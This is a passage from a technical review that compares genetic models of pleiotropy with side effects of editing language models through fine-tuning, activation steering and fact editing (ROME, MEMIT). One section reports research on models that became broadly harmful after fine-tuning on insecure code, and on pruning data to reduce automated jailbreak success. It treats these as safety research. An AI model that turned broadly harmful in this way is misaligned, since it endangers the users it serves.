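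The calculation works as long as no behavior's gradient is an exact linear combination of the others. With billions of weights and a few dozen listed behaviors, this is almost always true, so some small edit changes one listed behavior and leaves the rest alone. Strong coupling between behaviors only makes that edit larger. Null-space methods for changing stored facts similarly rely on weight changes that leave other facts alone. The same algebra applies to steering, with gradients taken with respect to activations.

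### Why the M-matrix is the closer match

Because a single trained network has no population, the M-matrix, which records the variances and covariances that new mutations produce, fits it better than the G-matrix does. Hummer (2024), in *From the pattern backwards to the process*, relates the two through a model that Günter Wagner introduced in 1984. The model has a table of the effect of each genetic locus on each trait. That table plays the same part as J, with loci in place of weights. In the notation used here,

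M = JJᵀ

G = JVJᵀ

V contains the variances and covariances of the gene variants in the population. It depends on how common each variant is and on which variants individuals tend to inherit together. Two populations with the same J could respond differently to the same selection because their V differs.

For a network, M describes the effects of random changes to the weights. If δ consists of independent random numbers with variance σ², the resulting score changes Jδ have the covariance matrix σ²JJᵀ. The same matrix also predicts the response to a gradient step. In organisms, selection works on the variants already present, so the response over one generation depends on G, and M doesn't generally predict it. M matters because mutation replenishes those variants.

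Biologists measure M with mutation accumulation experiments. They start from an inbred population, split it into separate lines, and let mutations build up with as little selection as possible. They then estimate M by dividing the covariances of the traits across lines by the number of generations. Hansen and Houle recommend applying their measures to M as well as G.

The network version of this experiment takes little compute. *Neural Thickets* (2026) added random noise to all the weights of pretrained models and found copies that did better on particular tasks. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search for nine behaviors and a math benchmark, with 300 noisy copies at each noise size. Both searches were meant to find improved models, but scoring every copy on every behavior would give an estimate of M. With 300 copies, the standard error of a correlation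 near zero is about 0.06, before counting any noise in the scores. This is enough precision to detect a correlation of 0.6, but not to rule out the weak correlations that can add up to a serious restriction.

An M-matrix from random noise may also reveal less about a network's internal organization than it seems to. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found that small random changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. Adding a random bias to the logits worked as well as changing the weights, or better, on most reasoning tasks. Two behaviors might therefore be correlated across noisy copies mostly because both depend on the same word preferences.

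### Hidden pleiotropy

A zero in JJᵀ does not show that two behaviors use different weights. Consider a network with only two weights and these behaviors:

B_1 = θ_1 + θ_2

B_2 = θ_1 − θ_2

The gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. Training the network to raise B_1 increases both weights by the same amount, so their effects on B_2 cancel. By this measure, the behaviors are completely separate.

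Suppose θ_1 is 3 and θ_2 is 1, which makes the scores 4 and 2. Switching off θ_1 changes them to 1 and −1, and switching off θ_2 changes them to 3 and 3, so either ablation affects both behaviors.

This is hidden pleiotropy in a network. *Constraints Evolve* (Pavličev and Cheverud, 2015) explains that in organisms, pleiotropic effects cancel across genes, so the genetic correlation does not show them. This canceling is one possible way to reconcile universal pleiotropy with the weak correlations that biologists often observe between traits.

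Hummer generated gene effects at random and calculated how often they canceled. Such hidden pleiotropy was very improbable, especially with many traits, so Hummer concludes that uncorrelated traits more likely have few genes in common.

That conclusion probably does not carry over to large networks. If each of k weights has independent random effects on two behaviors, the cosine of the angle between the two behaviors' gradients is typically around 1/√k, or 0.001 for a million weights. An exact zero would be unlikely, but the correlation would be too small to matter or measure, even though every weight affected both behaviors. Real gradients aren't random in this way, but perpendicular gradients in a large network are still weak evidence that different parts handle the two behaviors.

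This matters less when editing by gradient descent, because the cancellation keeps the side effect small. It matters a great deal for ablation, or for any method that changes only a few weights, because the editor then needs to know how each weight or unit affects each behavior. Those individual effects can't be read from JJᵀ, which sums over all the weights.

### What changes with the optimizer and the coordinates

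Adam, a more common method for language models than plain gradient descent, uses a larger step size for weights whose recent gradients have been small. A simplified description is

δ = ηPJᵀβ

where P is a diagonal matrix with a separate multiplier for each weight. The change in behavior becomes

ΔB ≈ η JPJᵀβ

This has the same form as G = JVJᵀ. The multipliers in P determine how readily each weight changes, much as the variation in V determines how readily selection can act through each gene.

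Changing the multipliers can expose hidden pleiotropy. In the two-weight example, suppose the optimizer's multiplier for θ_1 is four times its multiplier for θ_2. Training on B_1 then raises θ_1 by 4 units for every unit of θ_2, so B_1 rises by 5 and B_2 by 3. The behaviors had no coupling under plain gradient descent and now have a correlation of 0.6. If the developer freezes θ_2, both behaviors always rise by the same amount. Adam's multipliers also change during training and depend on the data, so side effects predicted from a matrix computed for plain gradient descent may be wrong.

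Developers often freeze most of a model during fine-tuning to save memory. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) show in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that the neural tangent kernel is a sum of contributions from the trainable layers, so it depends on which layers are trained. They computed the kernel for RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both, was about 6,800 when they trained one set of weights in three layers and about 450 when they trained another set in the same layers. The kernel compares inputs, but a matrix that compares behaviors by their gradients is also a sum over layers. Two behaviors could be strongly coupled in one layer and have the opposite coupling in another, so the couplings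 would cancel if both layers were trained but not if only one was.

Even with the same optimizer, two networks that behave identically can have different JJᵀ matrices. Many networks have units that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Doubling all the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the network's outputs. But it halves the gradients for the incoming weights and doubles those for the outgoing weights, so JJᵀ changes. JJᵀ therefore describes a network together with a way of training it.

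The participation ratio also depends on the scale of the behavior scores. In the example with unit variances and a correlation of 0.6, measuring trait 2 in units a tenth the size multiplies its scores by ten and lowers the ratio from 1.47 to 1.01, even though the traits are unchanged. The share of trait 1's response that remains when trait 2 is fixed is still 0.64, so it is safer to compare across studies.

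Hansen and Houle usually prefer to divide each trait by its mean, but this makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero, which a judge's ratings from 1 to 4 do not have. Dividing these ratings by a standard deviation is more sensible, although the result then depends on which answers or models were used to calculate the standard deviation.

### Large edits and curvature

All of these formulas treat J as constant, which is accurate only for small edits. A better approximation for behavior j is

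ΔB_j ≈ ∇B_j · δ + ½ δᵀH_jδ

where H_j is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the weights change. Suppose that a clean edit, with no first-order side effects, raises the target by 1 point and changes another behavior by 0.1 points through the second term. Making the edit ten times as large raises the target by about 10 points, but the side effect grows a hundredfold, also to 10 points.

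Strong coupling makes this worse. When two gradients of length one have an inner product of 0.95, the smallest clean edit has about ten times the squared length of the smallest unrestricted edit that achieves the same gain. If the curvature is similar in both directions, its second-order side effects will also be about ten times as large. An edit designed to avoid one side effect may therefore cause another.

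Curvature corresponds to what geneticists call epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on another. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) gives a simple formula for it. In its simulated organisms, the effect of locus i on a trait is

∂P/∂x_i = β_i + β_ij x_j

where P here is the value of the trait, β_i is the locus's own effect and β_ij is its interaction with locus j, whose state x_j is either 1 or −1. If β_i is 1 and β_ij is 0.5, the effect of locus i is 1.5 in some organisms and 0.5 in others. An entry of J can change in the same way when other weights change.

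Breeders have used epistasis to remove side effects. Pavličev and Cheverud describe a mutation in corn, *opaque-2*, that doubled the content of lysine, a nutrient, in part of the kernel but also made the kernels soft, bitter and vulnerable to insects. Breeders found variants of other genes that suppressed these effects, and combined them with the mutation to produce hard kernels that were still rich in lysine. This suggests that a network edit with bad side effects may become usable after changes elsewhere in the network, even if the first-order matrix makes the two behaviors look inseparable.

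For some behaviors, curvature may account for most of the side effect from the start. Pretraining reduces the loss on ordinary text, so the gradient of that loss should be fairly small by the end, but fine-tuning can still raise the loss through the second-order term. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared this term with the actual loss of models fine-tuned on computer code. The prediction was close when the learning rate and the amount of training were small. With more training or a higher learning rate, it usually overestimated the damage, so it was useful there only as a rough upper limit.

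### How far fine-tuning stays linear

Theorists distinguish two regimes of training. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move and the kernel stays nearly constant, while in the rich regime, the kernel changes along with the network's internal representations (*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, 2026). A G-matrix computed at the start should work well in the lazy regime. But a network with a fixed kernel does not learn new features, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the lazy regime therefore cannot be central to deep learning.

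Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has useful features, so it could be closer to the lazy regime than pretraining is. For small updates, the evidence supports this. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) updated Qwen3-4B-Instruct on individual facts and compared the change in the target word's logit with the first-order prediction. The two agreed closely up to a step size of 0.01, but the prediction failed at 0.1. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order errors of between 0.0008 and 0.018 for three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on two simple tasks. The supporting tests in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) cover only fine-tuning that moved the weights by 0.05% to 0.25% of their overall size.

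Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to keep fine-tuning linear by penalizing the distance from the original weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences, and on SST-2, the film review test. They measured the gap between the model's outputs and those of a linear approximation.

| Strength of penalty | Gap on CoLA | Accuracy on CoLA (%) | Gap on SST-2 | Accuracy on SST-2 (%) |
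|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

A penalty of 10 narrowed the gap on both tasks with almost no loss of accuracy, while a penalty of 50 was too strong. On SST-2, a penalty of 1 kept the weights far closer to their starting values than training without a penalty, but the gap still widened. Keeping the weights closer to their starting values therefore does not guarantee a better linear forecast, at least with a mild penalty.

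### Can gradients forecast side effects?

A forecast might be useful even if it only ranks edits by risk. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, tested this on a small language model trained to agree with its own majority answer to each problem. This kind of training can collapse, and in the worst case the model gives the same answer to every problem. Predictions from the kernel at the start of training ranked runs by their risk of collapse. They were much less useful as yes-or-no forecasts, because they underestimated collapse and were right no more often than a rule that always predicted it. Ding measured the kernel again during training and found that one reason was a change in the network's features, which weakened a coupling between problems that had protected against collapse.

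The same problem may affect forecasts of emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of harmful answers on other subjects. If gradient overlap explains the side effect, the insecure examples' gradients should be closer to those of the harmful answers than the secure examples' gradients are. The table shows how often this was true for a randomly chosen pair of one insecure and one secure example, where 0.5 is chance.

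| Model | Gradients before fine-tuning | Gradients after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

Before fine-tuning, the overlap was close to chance for Qwen and below chance for Mistral, so computing it in advance would have given a developer little or no warning. The coupling may have developed during fine-tuning, or the method may have missed it because Reddy and colleagues used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of layers.

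Gradients from an unmodified model did help with a broader safety problem. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it easier to trick into answering harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to find the 20% of examples in a public dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They removed these examples and trained three other models on the rest. The success rate of an automated attack fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When a language model instead read the examples and chose which 20% to remove, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%.

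Gradient overlaps at the start of training can therefore help a developer choose data or decide which side effects to test for first. They cannot show that an edit is safe, especially if the edit is large enough to change the network's features. Recomputing the overlaps during training would reveal some of the couplings that develop later, but the developer would still need to measure the behaviors after the edit.

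## Side effects of steering, measured across 67 behaviors

Gradient overlaps estimate only indirectly which behaviors will change together. Ong and colleagues measured this directly for steering, using 67 behaviors and three open-weight models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). For each model they produced a cross-effect matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the change in behavior j when they steer for behavior i.

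### Building the cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviors are habits and styles of an AI assistant, such as thoroughness, empathy, asking clarifying questions, writing unit tests and refusing borderline requests. For each behavior, the researchers took about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and averaged the difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair to get a steering direction. They then shifted the activations along it in one middle layer, at every position in the prompt and the answer.

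A direction counted as working only if it significantly changed its own behavior's score the intended way on at least one type of prompt and never significantly changed it the wrong way. This left 52 of the 67 behaviors steerable in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The rest stayed in the study as columns of the matrix, because steering other behaviors could still affect them.

Steering too strongly makes a model produce gibberish, which could look like a change in many behaviors at once. So the researchers found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and tested five evenly spaced strengths within it, from suppressing the behavior to strengthening it. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times. The prompts came from six sets, including coding tasks, messages from upset users and borderline harmful requests, because a tendency such as refusal appears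 only on requests the model might refuse. Across the 67 behaviors, this came to about 128,000 answers per model.

A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Let s_jp(α) be the score of behavior j on prompt p at steering strength α. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is

b_ijp = Σ (α − ᾱ) s_jp(α) / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength and the sums run over the 20 answers to that prompt. The average of these slopes over the 96 prompts is M_ij. Because the usable range of strengths differs between behaviors, Ong and colleagues report

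Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

where w_i is the width of the range. A value of 0.5 means that behavior j rises by half a point as the push on behavior i goes from the strongest suppression to the strongest encouragement. Steering an unmodified model one way covers only half of that range, so it should have about half the effect.

They then tested whether each average slope differed from zero by more than the variation among prompts would explain. Each Gemma model had 3,432 pairs to test, so an uncorrected 5% threshold would give about 170 false positives even if steering had no side effects. To limit these, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the n p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05k/n. The k smallest p-values count as significant, and on average no more than about 5% of them should be false positives.

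### How common the side effects are

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behavior | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

A few effects were much larger than the median. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative, or tendency to make unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors in the same model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

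As with the mouse loci, the count depends on the smallest effect the study could detect, typically 0.10 to 0.12 points, so many of the other pairs may have weaker links. The size of a side effect depended much more on which behavior it affected than on which one the researchers steered. Some behaviors change easily under almost any steering, so a developer could keep a list of them and test them after every edit.

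Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Disturbing the activations is therefore not enough to cause these side effects, although this control covered only six entries of the matrix.

The AI judge is a weaker part of the evidence. A second AI judge ranked answers very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. But one of the researchers also rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores reached the study's threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviors. Initiative and the use of examples, which appear in many of the strongest couplings, were not among the four. The side effects are therefore consistent across AI judges, but it is less certain that people would describe all of them the same way.

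### One axis from terse to elaborate

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It runs from answers with more examples, explanation and unrequested suggestions to answers that are minimal and punchy. The participation ratio, a count of effective dimensions, is about 2.3. When all the measured behaviors are put on the same scale, it is 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after the entries are shuffled.

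A low count of patterns means that mixing these steering directions gives an editor little independent control. If every direction raised initiative by two points for each point it lowered concision, no mixture could raise initiative without reducing concision. With about five patterns, an editor could set roughly five behaviors independently, and those settings would largely determine the other 62. Weaker patterns allow some further adjustment but need stronger steering, which may make the text incoherent.

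This limit applies only to these directions and their mixtures. As with small weight edits, there should almost always be another direction that changes one listed behavior and leaves the rest nearly unchanged, but averaging over contrasting prompts does not reliably find it.

The low count could also reduce the amount of testing needed, because testers could learn much about the other behaviors from a few well-chosen ones. But checking only whether answers have become more elaborate would miss most of the change in 43% to 50% of the significant side effects, where it lay outside the main axis.

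The axis might partly reflect the choice of behaviors. Many of the 67 involve adding something to an answer, such as examples, exercises, sources, caveats or next steps, so the judge might be scoring much the same thing under several names. Ong and colleagues checked this by scoring ordinary, unsteered answers. Those scores had 29 to 32 effective dimensions, so the judge was not just repeating one rating. But the contrast with the steered results is probably somewhat exaggerated, because scores of single answers contain random variation, which raises the number of effective dimensions, while each entry of the cross-effect matrix averages over 1,920 answers.

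A model in which steering changes an answer's length, which in turn changes the scores, accounted for only 11% to 19% of the variation in side effects. Adjusting the scores for length made the main axis more dominant. Mediated pleiotropy through word count therefore seems to be a minor cause, with most of the change being in what the answers contain. Some pairs of behaviors almost never occur together in ordinary answers, so they might be opposites by definition. These pairs were no more common among the side effects than among all pairs.

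These checks make it unlikely that the coupling is just duplicate scoring, but the 64% still depends on which behaviors were tested. A list with more tests of arithmetic, translation and factual recall would probably give a lower figure. The main axis also mattered less for the four core safety behaviors, where it accounted for 41% to 43% of the squared size of the significant side effects in the Gemma models and 60% in Qwen, compared with about 70% for all behaviors.

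### Why the effects differ by direction

Steering effects are not symmetric, unlike a G-matrix, where the entry for traits 1 and 2 is the same as the entry for traits 2 and 1. Among pairs of behaviors in which each significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Most of the opposite-sign pairs held up in a stricter test that required both effects to be significant in their original directions: 39 of 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

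Prompts can have the same kind of effect. When Cho and colleagues asked models to be expert, a judge rated the answer more efficient than a neutral one 66.0% of the time. When they asked for efficiency, the judge rated the answer more expert only 34.6% of the time. This may be because experts tend to get to the point, while someone in a hurry may leave out what an expert would include.

Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two steering directions. This measure cannot capture this asymmetry, because the angle between v_i and v_j is the same in either order. It gives the same prediction for the effect of behavior i on behavior j as for the reverse, so if the two effects have opposite signs, one prediction must be wrong.

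Later layers can produce the asymmetry. Let W be a matrix that approximates how a change at the steered layer alters the activations a few layers later, and let r_j be the direction at the later layer along which the score of behavior j rises. Then

M_ij ≈ (W v_i) · r_j

M_ji ≈ (W v_j) · r_i

These two need not be equal. For example, suppose the steering direction for behavior 1 and r_1 are both (1, 0), and the steering direction for behavior 2 and r_2 are both (0, 1). Suppose the layers in between turn a push of (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and a push of (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1). Steering behavior 1 then raises behavior 2 by 0.5, while steering behavior 2 lowers behavior 1 by 0.5. The steering directions are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero, which would suggest no side effects.

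In this example, steering along the gradient of each behavior's score avoids the problem. The gradient of score j with respect to the steered activations is Wᵀr_j, which is (1, −0.5) for behavior 1 and (0.5, 1) for behavior 2. These gradients are perpendicular, so a small push along either one leaves the other behavior unchanged. The matrix of gradient overlaps is symmetric because each behavior's gradient is both the direction used to push it and the vector that determines its response to other pushes. Difference-of-means steering uses a different vector for the push than the one that determines the response.

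In practice, cosine similarity predicted side effects poorly. It explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviors that Ong and colleagues had held out, and the best of several refinements explained at most 23%. The similarity between a steering direction and the refusal direction, a common safety check, had no positive correlation with the measured change in refusals, so a low value does not guarantee that steering is safe.

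Making two directions perpendicular does not reliably separate the behaviors either. Hahm and colleagues used models that had learned from documents about fictional characters, each with two behaviors, and steered the models toward one of the two. At the best combination of layer and strength, the other behavior appeared in 60% to 90% of answers, depending on the character. After they removed that behavior's direction from the steering vector, it still appeared in 60% to 80%. The same steering had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. The link therefore came from what the model had learned and did not depend on overlap between the two directions.

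### Forecasting side effects before steering

The formula (W v_i) · r_j can also predict side effects without any steering. Ong and colleagues estimated W and r_j from at most 2,039 ordinary answers per model. To find r_j, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts the judge's score for behavior j. They then compared the predicted and measured rankings of side effects, always for a behavior whose measured effects they had not used to make the predictions.

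The table gives the average rank correlation for newly steered behaviors, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Propagation through W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar behavior already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

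Propagation is better than cosine similarity but still far from the limit. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could detect well. Across all 67 behaviors, propagation's correlations were 0.22 to 0.30.

It did better at predicting whether a behavior would increase or decrease. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own top 10%, and a matched comparison found no clear difference between the two methods. Because of the asymmetry, similarity cannot predict every direction correctly, but most pairs of behaviors affect each other in the same direction, so it can still be right fairly often.

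The forecast is not a reliable way for a developer to find the worst side effects. The top tenth of its predictions included only 18% to 23% of the effects that proved to be among the largest, although it got the sign of those right at least 90% of the time. Listing the behaviors that usually change most was a better way to find large effects.

Most of the error came from the probes, not from W. Even when the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the real change in activations, the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.45. After they fitted new probes to measured side effects, the correlations for other steered behaviors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations therefore contain much of the information needed to forecast side effects well. But a direction that helps recognize a behavior in ordinary text often differs from the one along which steering changes it.

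### Steering compared with prompting

The results above all come from one steering method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a set of tests called SteerScope to compare 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two use prompts and two use fine-tuning. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, and most were tested on 500 concepts. A judge model rated how clearly each concept appeared, from 0 to 2.

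SteerScope has eleven measures of side effects. They cover fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, resistance to harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The composite score is the average loss as a share of each measure's range:

C = (1/11) Σ (loss on measure k) / (range of measure k)

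With methods whose strength can be adjusted, side effects generally grew as the concept became more prominent. A-PSR, a method that varies the push from word to word, raised concept scores by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite losses of 0.11 and 0.12, equivalent to losing 11 or 12 percentage points on every measure. Some weak pushes instead improved scores on the knowledge test, and these gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the push.

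Any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a good prompt also caused larger side effects overall. Results for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-9B, with English questions, show the difference on two of the eleven measures. All three columns use scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
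| Same fixed prompt for every concept | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference-of-means steering | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than the tailored prompt but with larger side effects. Difference-of-means steering, which Ong and colleagues used, did worse than the tailored prompt in all three columns. The effects of prompts also varied a great deal. The fixed prompt, which told the model to mention the concept even if it made no sense, made the answers much less relevant.

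The result depends little on how the eleven measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and the tailored prompt remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that does better.

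Prompting shows that the unmodified network can already express a concept with little damage to its other abilities. When steering causes more damage for the same gain, the extra damage comes from the method, not from an unbreakable link between behaviors. This is probably because an instruction can affect the output only where it is relevant, while a fixed steering vector pushes every word the same way. A-PSR's relative success is consistent with this explanation, since A-PSR adjusts the push to the current activations.

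*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested brief steering that starts at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the intended effect and did less harm to general abilities than steering throughout the answer. The balance between intended effect and harm was competitive with prompting and sometimes better. Ong and colleagues steered at every position, so briefer steering may cause smaller side effects than they measured.

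Zhu and Zhu also proved that the two methods can be equivalent in a limited sense. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens. Under certain conditions, a suitable change to one existing token's activations gives exactly the same output from one attention unit as adding a token to the prompt. The proof treats the rest of the context as fixed, and the match becomes less accurate as the activations at later positions diverge from those used to calculate the change.

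Prompts still have side effects. When Hahm and colleagues prompted their document-trained models for one behavior, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. Cho and colleagues found that Llama 3's concise answers were less expert, so they asked it to be both concise and expert. The judge then found its answers more expert than neutral ones in 71% of comparisons, up from 28%, but more concise in only 48%, down from 81%. Adding a steering vector for expertise instead lowered the concision figure further, to 37%. But asking Qwen3 to be both polite and efficient improved both scores over asking for politeness alone. Some links between behaviors are therefore real trade-offs, at least for these methods, while a clearer request is enough to overcome others.

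## Side effects of changing facts in the weights

Steering and prompting affect a model only while the added vector or instruction is present. To replace an outdated fact permanently, a developer can change the weights instead. This edit targets a very narrow behavior, such as the model's answer when asked which city the Space Needle is in, so it tests how finely an editor can separate behaviors.

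### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. This part has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a fixed function, produces a list of activations k. The second, W, turns them into an output

v = Wk

which the model adds to its running activations. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated k as a key and v as the value stored under it. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value carries information about it, including its location in Seattle.

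"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing to look for the layers involved in recalling a fact. This method adds noise to the subject's name, which makes the right answer less likely, and then restores the original activations one place at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the subject's last token, brought back 8.7 of those points.

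Their editing method, ROME, first computes the subject's key k\*, averaged over a set of short contexts. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. If r = v\* − Wk\* is the required change in the value, the new matrix is

W′ = W + r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C describes how keys vary together and is estimated from keys sampled from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Among all the changes to W that achieve this, ROME's has the smallest total squared effect on the values of the sampled keys. The change is rank-one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

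ROME worked best in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. This seemed to confirm that tracing shows where to edit, but the 2023 finding that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer for a given fact undermined that conclusion. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. If so, an editor does not need to find the layer that holds it now. Later results fit this view. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a single matrix, in layer 22 of Llama 3 8B and layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B, and more than 99% of 3,000 edits succeeded in each model.

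### How the change leaks to other facts

Let k_j be the key of some other fact. The edit changes its value by

(W′ − W)k_j = p_j r, where p_j = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k_j) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

So the other fact receives the same change r as the edited one, multiplied by a number that measures how much the two keys overlap. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao et al., 2024) derived this formula and extended it to repeated edits. The other fact is unaffected only if the keys are perpendicular after rescaling by C, and superposition makes that unlikely to hold for every pair.

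In the simplest case, all keys have length one and C is the identity matrix, so p_j is the inner product of the two keys. If an edit changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, a building whose key has an inner product of 0.1 with the Space Needle's key gets a tenth of the same shift. That may well be too small to change the model's answer.

Many such leaks can add up. After n edits, the value of fact j has changed by p_1r_1 + p_2r_2 + … + p_nr_n. If all the changes point the same way, ten edits with overlaps of 0.1 change an untargeted fact as much as one full edit would. If their directions are unrelated, the sum grows with the square root of n, so the same change takes about 100 edits. Even with overlaps of 0.01, 2,000 unrelated edits add up to about 0.45 of a full edit. Leaks also change facts that were edited earlier, and the first ones receive leaks from all the later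 edits.

Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps among 128 facts in eleven models. Most were close to zero, especially in larger models, but a few were very large. In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00, as did "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer also makes the model give French for Bukovsky. The key comes from the last token of the name, and the names in each pair end in the same characters, so keys in the first layer may represent little more than that ending. Other pairs overlap in other layers.

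Two facts about the same subject can have identical keys. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model computes the key at "Jordan", where it cannot use later tokens such as "sport". The key is the same if the sentence continues with Jordan's birthplace instead, so the edit adds all of r there too. Only the choice of v\* can protect the birthplace. ROME therefore penalizes values that change the model's predictions after "Michael Jordan is a". A rank-one edit can thus separate different subjects much more easily than different facts about one subject.

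### From one edit to thousands

A single ROME edit causes little spillover to other subjects. To test this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of false facts to insert, each paired with questions about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. For example, changing Pierre Curie's field to medicine should not change Robert Millikan's. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the original answer a higher probability than the inserted one on 78.1% of these questions. It did so on 75.4% after a ROME edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

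MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once. Its change to a layer is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, the columns of R are the required changes in their values, and C₀ is a covariance like ROME's, multiplied by a factor that is typically 15,000. A larger factor protects old facts better but stores new ones less exactly. MEMIT solves for all the new facts together, so it accounts for overlaps among them, and it spreads the change over several layers.

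After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME, which was applied one fact at a time. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6% with MEMIT and to 0.9% with ROME. However, those questions were chosen at random, and the ROME paper had noted that random samples are insensitive to spillover because it mostly affects similar subjects.

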